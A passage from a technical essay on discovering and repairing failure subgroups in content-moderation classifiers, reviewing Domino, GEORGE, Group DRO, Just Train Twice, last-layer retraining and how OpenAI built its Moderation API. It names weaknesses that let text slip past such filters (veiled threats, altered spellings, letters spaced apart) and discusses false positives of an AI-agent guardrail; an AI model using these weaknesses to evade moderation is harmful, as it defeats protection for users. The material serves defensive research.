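| RoBERTa, COVID tweets | 55.1% | 46.5% | 47.6% |

Generated examples helped a lot on questions and news, but most of the gain did not depend on the descriptions. On questions, DistilBERT gained 20.7 points with descriptions and 19.6 without. The patches were also large relative to the original training data. For news, 1,000 new articles increased DistilBERT's training set of 1,500 by two thirds.

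On the COVID tweets, RoBERTa got worse by 7.5 points with 1,000 generated examples, but by only 3.3 points with 500. DistilBERT gained 1.4 points with 1,000 examples and 3.9 points with 500, so the second 500 examples hurt both models. The generated tweets may have had unreliable sentiment labels or differed too much from real tweets. One description for these tweets, about combating price gouging, names a topic but doesn't explain why the classifier misjudged the sentiment.

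The results for the error clusters look much better. After DistilBERT was retrained, the median error rate in these clusters fell from 100% to 0% on questions and from 72.7% to 27.8% on COVID tweets. But Menon and Srivastava measured this on the same validation cases they had used to form the clusters, and the language model had seen some of those cases when it wrote the new examples. The measurement is therefore close to checking whether the patched examples pass, and it can't show whether retraining repaired the underlying weakness or only masked it. Overall accuracy on the tweets rose by only 1.4 points.

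The pair also used the descriptions to choose real examples for people to label. This mostly worked less well than the standard approach of choosing the examples the classifier was least confident about, especially when the labeling budget was small. But low confidence may be a poor guide to the harm a safety classifier misses, because a veiled threat scored at 0.05 looks like a confident decision.

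Descriptions seemed to help people understand the errors. In a study with 24 participants, those who read descriptions were right 79.2% of the time about whether new cases belonged to an error cluster, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples.

### Whether a described group is a real failure

A description can fit a group of errors well and still be wrong about where the classifier fails. Even if twenty missed messages all mention a school, the classifier may catch most harmful messages about schools. An algorithm that looks for errors will tend to select the missed messages and leave out the ones the classifier caught.

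Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied this problem with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. The students saw groups from Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, as well as random sets of errors, and wrote down where they thought the model failed. The researchers then gathered a new sample of images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on this sample was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for the object.

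Of the 136 descriptions for which the team found enough images, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino was useful, but a developer who relied on the descriptions based on its groups would have been misled by about a quarter of them, looking for a failure that did not exist or was much smaller than it seemed.

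How well a description fitted its group did not predict whether it was correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two algorithms. Three students described each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one description differed from the others. The study used everyday photographs, and experienced moderators might do better with comments. Even so, a developer should collect fresh cases that fit a description and measure the error rate on them before making a patch. The same cases can later help test the patch.

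### No answer key for real data

Researchers can calculate a success rate such as Domino's 36% only when they know which subgroups an algorithm should find, and with real data they don't. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues therefore first tested a version of Domino on chest X-rays with two artificial marks, treating one as known and the other as hidden. The algorithm found subgroups that reflected the large differences in accuracy caused by the hidden mark, which an analysis based on the known mark had missed.

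On real images of skin lesions, the same method found a subgroup of 738 images on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. The team could not tell how many other failures the search had missed. Raising γ exposed larger differences in accuracy, but beyond some point it made the groups less uniform. The researchers set γ just below that point, at 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin images.

Their version forms groups without true labels, so a developer could apply it to live traffic, perhaps together with novelty scores, which measure how much a message differs from the training data. Someone would still have to label a sample from each group to measure its error rate.

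### Errors that embeddings hide

Like k-means on the X-rays, Domino can only separate cases that its embeddings already separate. Eyuboglu and colleagues found evidence of this in tests on photographs. The share of the ten top-ranked cases in a group that belonged to the target subgroup was, on average, nearly 15 percentage points lower with the trained classifier's own activations than with embeddings from outside networks. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading correlate, probably because its activations then contained information about the correlate, just as a detector that relies on chest drains has to represent drains.

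Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that a network's embedding may hide a variation that causes errors. Training teaches the network to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as noise from a particular scanner. They therefore worked directly with the image signal. They used a Fourier transform to split each X-ray into coarse and fine patterns, measured the average strength at each level of detail, and clustered the images by the shape of this profile.

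A classifier of pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, had an AUC of 0.645 on the worst cluster from one test collection, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 on groups defined by age, sex or camera view. This is only indirect evidence against embeddings, because the clusters were compared with groups based on recorded properties, not with groups found by a method such as Domino. The worst of several clusters will also tend to look bad partly by chance, especially if it is small.

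Text classifiers could have a similar blind spot. An embedding that captures meaning may place "k1ll" close to "kill", which is normally an advantage. But if the classifier fails on altered spellings, its failures will be spread across many topics and may never form a cluster. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative method that looks for combinations of words or word fragments that distinguish a classifier's errors from its correct decisions, favouring a short list of patterns that don't repeat each other. This method could find a recurring phrase like "it would be a shame", but would have more trouble with threats that share no wording.

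### Error groups in newer systems

Much of the early work on subgroup discovery dealt with images. Hua, Jin and colleagues, in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, created a benchmark for text classifiers because there had been little research on them. More recent tools generate new test cases instead of searching a fixed dataset. *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from existing benchmarks, generates further questions for a language model and clusters the ones it gets wrong. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. *ProbeLLM* interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways, although more errors could also produce more clusters without being more varied.

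*Agent MechSuits* (2026) groups the errors of AGrail, a guardrail for AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. AGrail used GPT-4o to judge whether each step was harmful, and most of its errors were false positives. In 15 cases it flagged harmless commands for inspecting logs or errors, apparently because they contained words that looked risky. In three others it flagged a step in which the agent had refused a harmful task or had not carried it out. These numbers are small, but a developer could add these specific harmless cases to a patch, and they would be easy to overlook in an overall false positive rate.

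## Training for the worst group on online comments

A developer can change how much the existing examples count in training instead of adding examples of a missed kind of harm. Researchers often test this on CivilComments, a benchmark drawn from the Jigsaw collection of online comments. Each comment is labeled toxic or not toxic and marked for which of eight identities it mentions, if any. Combining the two labels with the eight identities gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

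Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a classifier on these comments in the ordinary way, starting from the language model BERT. It was right about 92.6% of all comments, but its accuracy varied widely between groups:

| Identity mentioned | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 57.4% | 96.3% |
| Muslim | 62.1% | 89.4% |
| Other religion | 62.9% | 93.4% |
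| Female | 64.7% | 94.7% |
| Male | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| White | 68.6% | 84.7% |
| LGBTQ | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Black | 74.6% | 74.6% |

The classifier missed more than 40% of the toxic comments that mention Christians and wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless comments that mention Black people. It may have treated mentions of some identities as a sign of toxicity because they appear more often in toxic training comments. Since the identities are already labeled, CivilComments tests whether a method can repair known groups, not whether a discovery algorithm can find unknown ones.

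### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the overall average loss of plain training with the largest of the groups' average losses, and minimises that:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> (1/n<sub>g</sub>) Σ<sub>i in g</sub> ℓ(θ; x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, n<sub>g</sub> for the size of group g, and ℓ for the loss on an example x<sub>i</sub> with label y<sub>i</sub>.

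*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier algorithm, which trains only on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. The paper's own algorithm gives every group a weight q<sub>g</sub>, and the weights add up to one. At each step, it multiplies each weight by e<sup>ηℓ<sub>g</sub></sup>, where ℓ<sub>g</sub> is the group's current loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one again. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

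Suppose the messages from the worked example form three groups with equal starting weights, and η is 0.5:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Other harmful messages | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Veiled threats | 3.0 | 0.33 | 4.48 | 0.66 |

In plain training, the twenty veiled threats among 100,000 messages have a combined weight of 0.0002. Here their weight is 0.66, more than 3,000 times as much. This example uses a large step size to make the change easy to see. With the step size of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, the weight of the veiled threats would rise only from 0.333 to 0.339. A group's weight grows with its accumulated loss, so a group dominates only after its loss has stayed high for many steps.

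A simpler option is to fix the weights in advance, for example by giving every group equal weight regardless of its size. Sagawa and colleagues found that this came within six points of Group DRO on two image datasets. But on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a misleading cue, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with plain training and 77.7% with Group DRO. Equal weights don't account for some groups being harder to learn than others. Choosing better fixed weights may not help, because the team also proved that, for a neural network, there may be no fixed group weights that lead to the solution with the lowest worst-group loss.

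### Why small groups need strong regularisation

A large neural network can memorise its training data, classifying every example correctly with high confidence. The loss for every group is then close to zero, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. The network may still fail on new cases from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. They compared the usual regularisation with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training image.

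| Training on CelebA | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, usual penalty | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Plain, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With the usual penalty, Group DRO made no difference. With the strong penalty, the network could no longer fit all the images. Plain training then did poorly on the small group, while Group DRO kept accuracy on that group high. For BERT on the sentence pairs, stopping training early helped, but a stronger penalty did not.

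A model's accuracy also tends to fall more on small groups between training and new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where n<sub>g</sub> is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. At C = 2, this adds 0.45 to the loss of a group of 20 messages but only 0.006 to that of a group of 99,000. On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

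The smallest group in these experiments had 56 images. With only twenty veiled threats, Group DRO could put two thirds of the weight on a few phrases from one or two writers. Regularisation makes those phrases harder to memorise, but it doesn't add variety to the examples. Training this way could therefore cause the same masking that a small patch might cause.

Small groups are also a problem for larger language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using 448 training messages and nine categories of uneven size. On the three smaller models, standard Group DRO lowered F1 for the main categories by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. One reason they give is that a training batch may contain few or no examples of a rare category, so the category's measured loss fluctuates.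 Their method smooths the losses over time and raises the weight only of groups that remain difficult. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by only about one point on average.

### Two methods that need fewer group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive when people have to read each comment for all the identities it mentions. Just Train Twice avoids this by using a first model's mistakes as a substitute:

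1. Train a model in the plain way, but stop early, before it can memorise the hard examples.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from the start, counting each of these examples several times.

For CivilComments, Liu and colleagues trained the first model for two passes through the data, then counted each of its errors six times when training the second. The method still needs a smaller validation set with group labels to choose these settings. Choosing them by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 images worked as well as one ten times as large, but with half of the 119 images, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

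In another test on the bird photographs, the team replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so for this dataset the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular errors. If the same is true of safety classifiers, a developer might be able to patch a missed message with any varied sample of the same kind, even if it doesn't include that message or others the classifier missed.

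Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer retraining method that Kirichenko and colleagues tested on the bird photographs, needs group labels only for a small balanced set. To balance the set, they keep every example from the smallest group and sample the same number from each of the other groups. They fit a new last layer to each of ten such sets and average the results. The examples should come from data the network has not trained on.

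### Results on CivilComments

All three methods raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to about 70%, at different costs to average accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 92.6% | 57.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 91.1% | 69.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Plain training | 92.1% | 55.6% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
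| DFR | 87.2% | 70.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

These gains may have little to do with the identity groups. The first model in Just Train Twice labelled nearly every comment harmless. It misclassified 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, nearly as large a share of those that mention each other identity, and almost none of the harmless comments. The published figures imply that about 11% of the training comments are toxic, and that counting that model's errors six times raises the toxic share of the total weight to roughly 40%. The method therefore mostly balanced the toxic and harmless classes, without special emphasis on any identity.

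Group DRO didn't use the 16 groups either, because it can't handle overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues gave it four groups, dividing comments by whether they were toxic or harmless and whether they mentioned any identity. An earlier version that only distinguished mentions of Black people had a worst-group accuracy just 0.3 points higher. Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and harmless comments works about as well as Group DRO on this benchmark.

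Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments has much the same effect as lowering the classifier's threshold. If its scores are accurate probabilities and 11% of comments are toxic, this is like lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.11. The extra false flags would explain the drop in average accuracy. Group DRO's average accuracy was no higher than the roughly 89% a classifier could get by calling every comment harmless. The lower threshold might also explain why all three methods stopped near 70%. It reduces accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people, which was already only 74.6%, so these comments may become the new worst group. A fairer test would compare the methods at the same false positive rate.

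Balancing is a strong baseline elsewhere too. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which shrinking the larger classes, or sampling all classes equally often, improved accuracy across groups. But balancing doesn't always match more elaborate methods. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, training on equal numbers of examples from each group reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs, close to Group DRO's 91.4%. On the sentence pairs, it reached only 68.9%, against Group DRO's 77.7%.

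### Missing features or a misplaced boundary

If DFR fixes a failure, the model had already learned the necessary features, and only the last layer's boundary between harmful and harmless was wrong.

Suppose a classifier has two features, one for violent words and one for a menacing tone, each either 0 or 1. The old last layer gives violent words a weight of 4 and a menacing tone a weight of 0.5, then subtracts 3. The new layer uses weights of 1 and 6 and subtracts 3.5. A standard function converts each total into a score between 0 and 1.

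| Message | Violent words | Menace | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Veiled threat | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Review of a violent film | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Sincere worry about a child | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the old layer misses the veiled threat and flags the film review, while the new layer classifies all four comments correctly. Without the menace feature, the veiled threat and the parent's sincere worry would both be represented as (0, 0). Any last layer would give them the same score, so a patch to that layer could catch the threat only by flagging the parent's comment too. To separate the two, the developer would have to retrain earlier layers or use a different model.

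Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence of misplaced boundaries in image classification. They trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On photographs with mixed backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%. The network had learned what the birds look like, even though it could have classified every training image by the background alone.

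They also found a limit when they tested images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture determined the correct label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and got every mismatched image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the correct label if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise. A safety classifier trained only on threats with violent words might not learn to recognise menace, unless the underlying language model had already learned it from other text.

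When retraining the last layer fails, an earlier layer may still contain the needed feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to features selected from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

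The diagnosis is less clear for CivilComments. The rise from 55.6% to 70.1% is consistent with a misplaced decision boundary, but much of it may come from balancing the two classes. The remaining errors could come from missing features, wrong labels or the trade-off between accuracy on toxic comments and accuracy on harmless ones.

### Last-layer retraining with eight examples per group

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested DFR with far less data. It compared several correction methods on nine image datasets, eight of which had 800 training images each, with only eight images in each minority group. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine datasets.

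| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-level squares, two small groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Smiling faces, one small group | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Tissue samples, two small groups | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

These results may be weaker evidence than they first appear against the idea that the features are usually present, because Group DRO adjusted every layer. Delzer and Bender suggest that on the squares, where the correct and misleading features are both simple levels of brightness, earlier layers may separate the two better than the last layer does.

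But the test also put DFR at a disadvantage. The pair balanced its examples by reusing training images, against the advice of Kirichenko and colleagues, so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so their loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the last layer. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially misclassified 18% of them, DFR beat Group DRO. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the features were missing on the other datasets, but it does show that DFR needs more than a handful of examples, preferably ones the network hasn't already memorised.

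Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent method in the study, adds new training examples. It alters an image until the classifier changes its decision, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. On the smiling faces in the table, this raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%. The teacher in this experiment was a model trained on balanced data. A developer facing a new failure wouldn't have such a model, so a person would need to do the checking. On one version of the tissue samples, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

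### Using clusters as groups

GEORGE, the method that Sohoni and Dunnmon introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind*, combines a search for subgroups with Group DRO and needs no group labels at all. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the plain way and take the features from just before its last layer.
2. Compress these features into fewer numbers while keeping similar cases close together.
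3. Cluster the cases within each class separately.
4. Treat each cluster as a group and train a new classifier with Group DRO.
5. During this training, keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster in a validation set.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters by how well they separate. For each case, it computes (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other members of the case's cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 indicate clear separation. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, so GEORGE also splits the data more finely and discards splits that look spurious.

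One reason to expect such clusters to contain the failures is that a classifier must perform equally well on two subgroups whose features have exactly the same distribution. A large difference in accuracy therefore means that the features differ at least somewhat. But that difference may not help correct the errors. Veiled threats, for example, could form a cluster clearly separate from explicit threats and still overlap completely with sincere worries. GEORGE would then find the subgroup but be unable to correct the classifier's errors on it by moving the decision boundary.

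The 2022 revision of the paper tests GEORGE on four image datasets and no text datasets. Worst-subclass accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on bird photographs and from 93.9% to 95.7% on handwritten digits. The bird gain was over 22 points when the validation set contained more birds on unusual backgrounds. On skin lesions, the AUC for the hardest subclass, lesions that required a biopsy, stayed at about 0.875, and Group DRO with the true subclass labels didn't improve it either. This suggests that the features or the images lacked the necessary information, and that rarity wasn't the problem.

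On the celebrity portraits, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass, blond men, from 40.3% to 53.7%, while Group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 89.3%. GEORGE fell short because of its clustering. The best cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but only 14% of its images showed blond men, so most of the additional weight went to images of other people. When Sohoni and Dunnmon clustered embeddings from a separately pretrained network, 93% of the images in the best cluster showed blond men, and accuracy rose to 87.3%. The same embeddings worked less well on the other three datasets, and a developer without subclass labels would have trouble knowing which embeddings to use.

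The clusters can also help with auditing, although they tend to understate how badly a classifier does on its worst subclass. A bird photograph classifier with standard training had an accuracy of 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true subclass.

### Groups inside groups

Worst-group training gives little protection to a subgroup that nobody has named. If all 1,000 harmful messages in the worked example form one group with a weight of 0.5, the twenty veiled threats have a combined weight of 0.01. That is fifty times their weight in plain training, but they still carry only 2% of the weight in the group's average loss, so the classifier can do well on the group while missing all of them.

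Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, created a failure of this kind in CivilComments. They removed every toxic comment that mentions both Black and White people from the training data. In the test data, all toxic comments that mention Black people also mention White people. The group "toxic, mentions Black people" therefore contains different kinds of comments in training and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% for Group DRO and 40.8% for DFR, compared with 36.8% for plain training.

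One response is to ignore groups and minimise the average loss on the highest-loss fraction of examples. In theory this protects any subgroup of at least that size. When Liu and colleagues tried it on the original CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose only from 57.4% to 60.5%. The best of the three fractions they tried was one half, which is far too large to single out twenty messages in 100,000. A much smaller fraction might consist mostly of mislabelled examples, as the highest-loss reviews in the Amazon data did.

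Shen and colleagues instead kept the groups but trained the classifier to withstand small changes to each comment's features, using validation data to learn the size of these changes. This raised worst-group accuracy on the altered comments to 59.5%. A version without the feature changes reached 57.9%, so most of the gain came from using validation data to guide training. Average accuracy was 78.5%, about nine points lower than with Group DRO.

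## OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier

In 2022 OpenAI launched the Moderation API, a service that checks text for harmful content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind the service and patched the failures it found. The classifier was a small GPT model with a separate output for each of eight categories. Five were broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three covered severe cases (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence).

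Some of these harms were very rare. Of the user prompts the team sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained threatening hate. At those rates, someone labelling random prompts would have to read about 250,000 to find 100 examples of self-harm and almost 600,000 to find 100 of threatening hate.

Public datasets contain more harmful text, but classifiers trained on them did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic. The datasets consisted mostly of short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while real prompts were usually much longer, and many included sample questions and answers for the language model to imitate. The datasets also contained accidental patterns, one of which the team identified as the likely cause of a failure.

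### The phrase "all immigrants"

The classifier could flag the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful even when nothing else was said about immigrants. The training data had 21 examples with this phrase, all from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, and 17 of them were hateful. One of the four harmless ones was "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail." A classifier that flagged every text with the phrase would have classified 81% of these examples correctly without learning anything about threats or insults.

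To find such phrases, the team used input reduction, which removes words or word fragments from a text one at a time as long as the classifier's score stays above a limit, here 0.8. The remaining text is enough to trigger the flag. Suppose a hateful comment about immigrants scores 0.95. If the score is still above 0.8 when only "all immigrants" remains, the classifier would flag the text even without the hateful part.

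Input reduction shortened the training examples from an average of 722 characters to 16. The team checked the resulting fragments against keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, and concluded that about 97% of them were unsafe. They reviewed the other 3% by hand. In some cases, punctuation had contributed to the score. Other fragments were nearly as long as the original text, a sign that the classifier had memorised it. The classifier also performed poorly on words spelled out with spaces between the letters.

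The 97% figure may be too favourable, because another company's classifier could have the same bias and also label a harmless phrase unsafe. Input reduction also needs a high-scoring text to start from, so it can explain why a classifier flags harmless messages but not why it misses a veiled threat that scores 0.05.

People who tried to break the classifier before each release found two more failures. It gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. It could also misclassify "I hate black cats!" as racist because of the word "black". An earlier version had classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

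### Paired templates

Markov and colleagues patched the bias with sentences made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish." They labeled a sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and harmless if it was a random object, such as a black blanket. They believe these contrasts trained the classifier to treat insults and identity terms as hateful only in combination.

The published examples support only half of this explanation. Both sentences in a pair contain the insult, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the classifier learns not to rely on it. But the identity term appears only in the hateful sentence. A classifier could therefore label every pair correctly by flagging all mentions of a demographic group, which is the fault the patch should correct. The black blanket example helps with the word "black", but not with "Latino" or "immigrants".

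Teaching the full rule takes a third kind of sentence, a neutral remark about a group, such as "My neighbours are immigrants." Under OpenAI's labelling rules, such remarks count as harmless, so the rest of the training data probably contained some. It is hard to tell whether there were enough to outweigh the templates.

### What 69,000 synthetic examples changed

Markov and colleagues trained three versions of the classifier. The first used about 90,000 public examples, some from academic datasets and some from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic. The table gives the AUPRC of each version on production traffic, averaged over three training runs. These runs did not use an additional technique that the team tested for adapting the classifier to OpenAI's traffic.

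| Category | Public data | + synthetic | + production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | .698 | .726 | .943 |
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
| Violence | .490 | .532 | .640 |
| Harassment | .258 | .326 | .453 |
| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .592 | .779 | .911 |
| Threatening hate | .393 | .570 | .851 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .093 | .443 |

The synthetic examples helped with hate, where AUPRC rose from .417 to .551, and helped even more with threatening hate and sexual content involving minors. They did little for self-harm, where AUPRC remained low, rising only from .063 to .086. For graphic violence, AUPRC fell from .165 to .093.

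That drop may be a side effect of the patch or noise. The validation set had about 5,500 samples. If its mix of content matched random traffic, it contained only about 14 cases of graphic violence and five of self-harm, so ranking a few of them differently would noticeably change the score.

The production samples had a much larger effect than the synthetic examples, although there were fewer of them. Average AUPRC over the eight categories rose by .07 with the synthetic examples and by another .26 with the production samples. Self-harm rose from .086 to .621. An obvious reason is that the production samples came from the same traffic as the test set. No version combined public and production data without the synthetic examples, so the table doesn't show how much the synthetic examples still contributed once the production samples were added.

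This patch was not small either, since its 69,000 examples enlarged the training set by more than three quarters and outnumbered the 21 examples with "all immigrants" by over 3,000 to one. The team still could not fully remove the bias, and the classifier might give higher hate scores to texts with the word "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts with the word "her". Markov and colleagues give no error rate for harmless sentences about demographic groups, before or after the patch. The higher AUPRC for hate shows that the classifier got better at ranking hateful texts in real traffic, but it could have done so while still flagging many harmless mentions of immigrants.

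### Synthetic data with unreliable labels

For some categories, the team had almost no examples. They wrote a prompt template for self-harm and had GPT-3 generate texts from it, varying details such as the narrator, the time of the event and the type of text. Each prompt also required a random word, such as "camera", to make the texts more varied. The published sample prompt forbids the phrase "self-harm", so the classifier couldn't just learn to rely on that phrase. Later, for subcategories that were still too rare, they prompted the model with real harmful examples, had people label the results and inspected them by hand. They report a noticeable improvement from this.

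In another experiment, training on a larger amount of synthetic data made the classifier worse. The team generated twice as many examples as the labelled training set contained and labelled them automatically, counting a text as harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text, without anyone reading it. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but mostly when they had only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that noise in the generated data harmed a classifier that already had a large, carefully labelled dataset. If a tenth of the automatic labels were wrong, for example, the number of wrong labels would equal a fifth of the original dataset.

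The team also searched for wrong labels in the human-labelled data. They split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then checked a random portion of the examples where the model disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of these labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed examples. This works for scattered mistakes, but if annotators consistently mislabel one kind of text, both models will probably learn the mistake and predict the same wrong labels.

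### Finding rare harm in live traffic

Production samples helped most, but random sampling finds very few harmful ones. The team therefore used active learning, in which the classifier's own scores help decide which texts people should label. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information and score every text with the current classifier.
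2. Select some texts at random, some that score above a threshold in at least one category, and some whose score is closest to 0.5.
3. Adjust the mix for variety. Texts are grouped by certain recorded properties, and a group with 100 times as many texts as another gets only 10 times the weight.
4. Have people label the selected texts, add them to the training data and retrain.

Markov and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing this with purely random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts and the team labelled about 2,000 of them.

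| Category | Random | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning had improved more in every category than the one trained on random texts, and the team reports up to tenfold gains for rare categories.

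At 0.67%, a round of 2,000 texts contains only about 13 examples of threatening hate, though random selection would yield fewer than one. Active learning made it feasible to collect these examples, but a category this rare still needs many rounds or some synthetic data.

Active learning is also less useful for hidden failure subgroups, because it mainly adds examples of harms that the classifier already partly recognises. Two of the three selection rules favour texts that the classifier scores as suspicious or uncertain, so a veiled threat with a very low score can enter the training data only through random selection. Even 2,000 random texts would contain one of the worked example's veiled threats only about a third of the time. The selected texts are also not representative of traffic, so anyone who estimates recall from them must correct for how they were chosen.

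### The current Moderation API

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the text-only classifier with a model based on GPT-4o, described in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The new model also accepts images and has new categories for advice on illegal acts. Markov and colleagues had acknowledged that only about 5% of their training samples were in languages other than English and that they had not rigorously tested the classifier on such text. The new model addressed this weakness, scoring higher than its predecessor in 98% of 40 languages on OpenAI's internal test, with an overall gain of 42%. In Telugu, its score was 6.4 times as high. The underlying language model, the training data and the categories may all have changed, so it isn't clear which change caused the improvement.

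This model is still in service. In its current guide, OpenAI lists 13 categories and warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate when it upgrades the model. A patch by OpenAI could therefore change how many messages a developer's threshold flags.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the company still builds its training data from real traffic, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples. It also gives AUPRC scores on what appears to be the same public test set that Markov and colleagues used. From the earlier model to the newer one, the score for graphic violence rose from .606 to .822 and harassment from .619 to .832, but hate barely changed, from .797 to .790. Some category definitions may have changed in between. The document warns that some identity bias may remain and repeats the earlier classifier's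 rise from .417 to .551 as evidence of progress, but it gives no newer measurement of the bias.

### Patching a written policy

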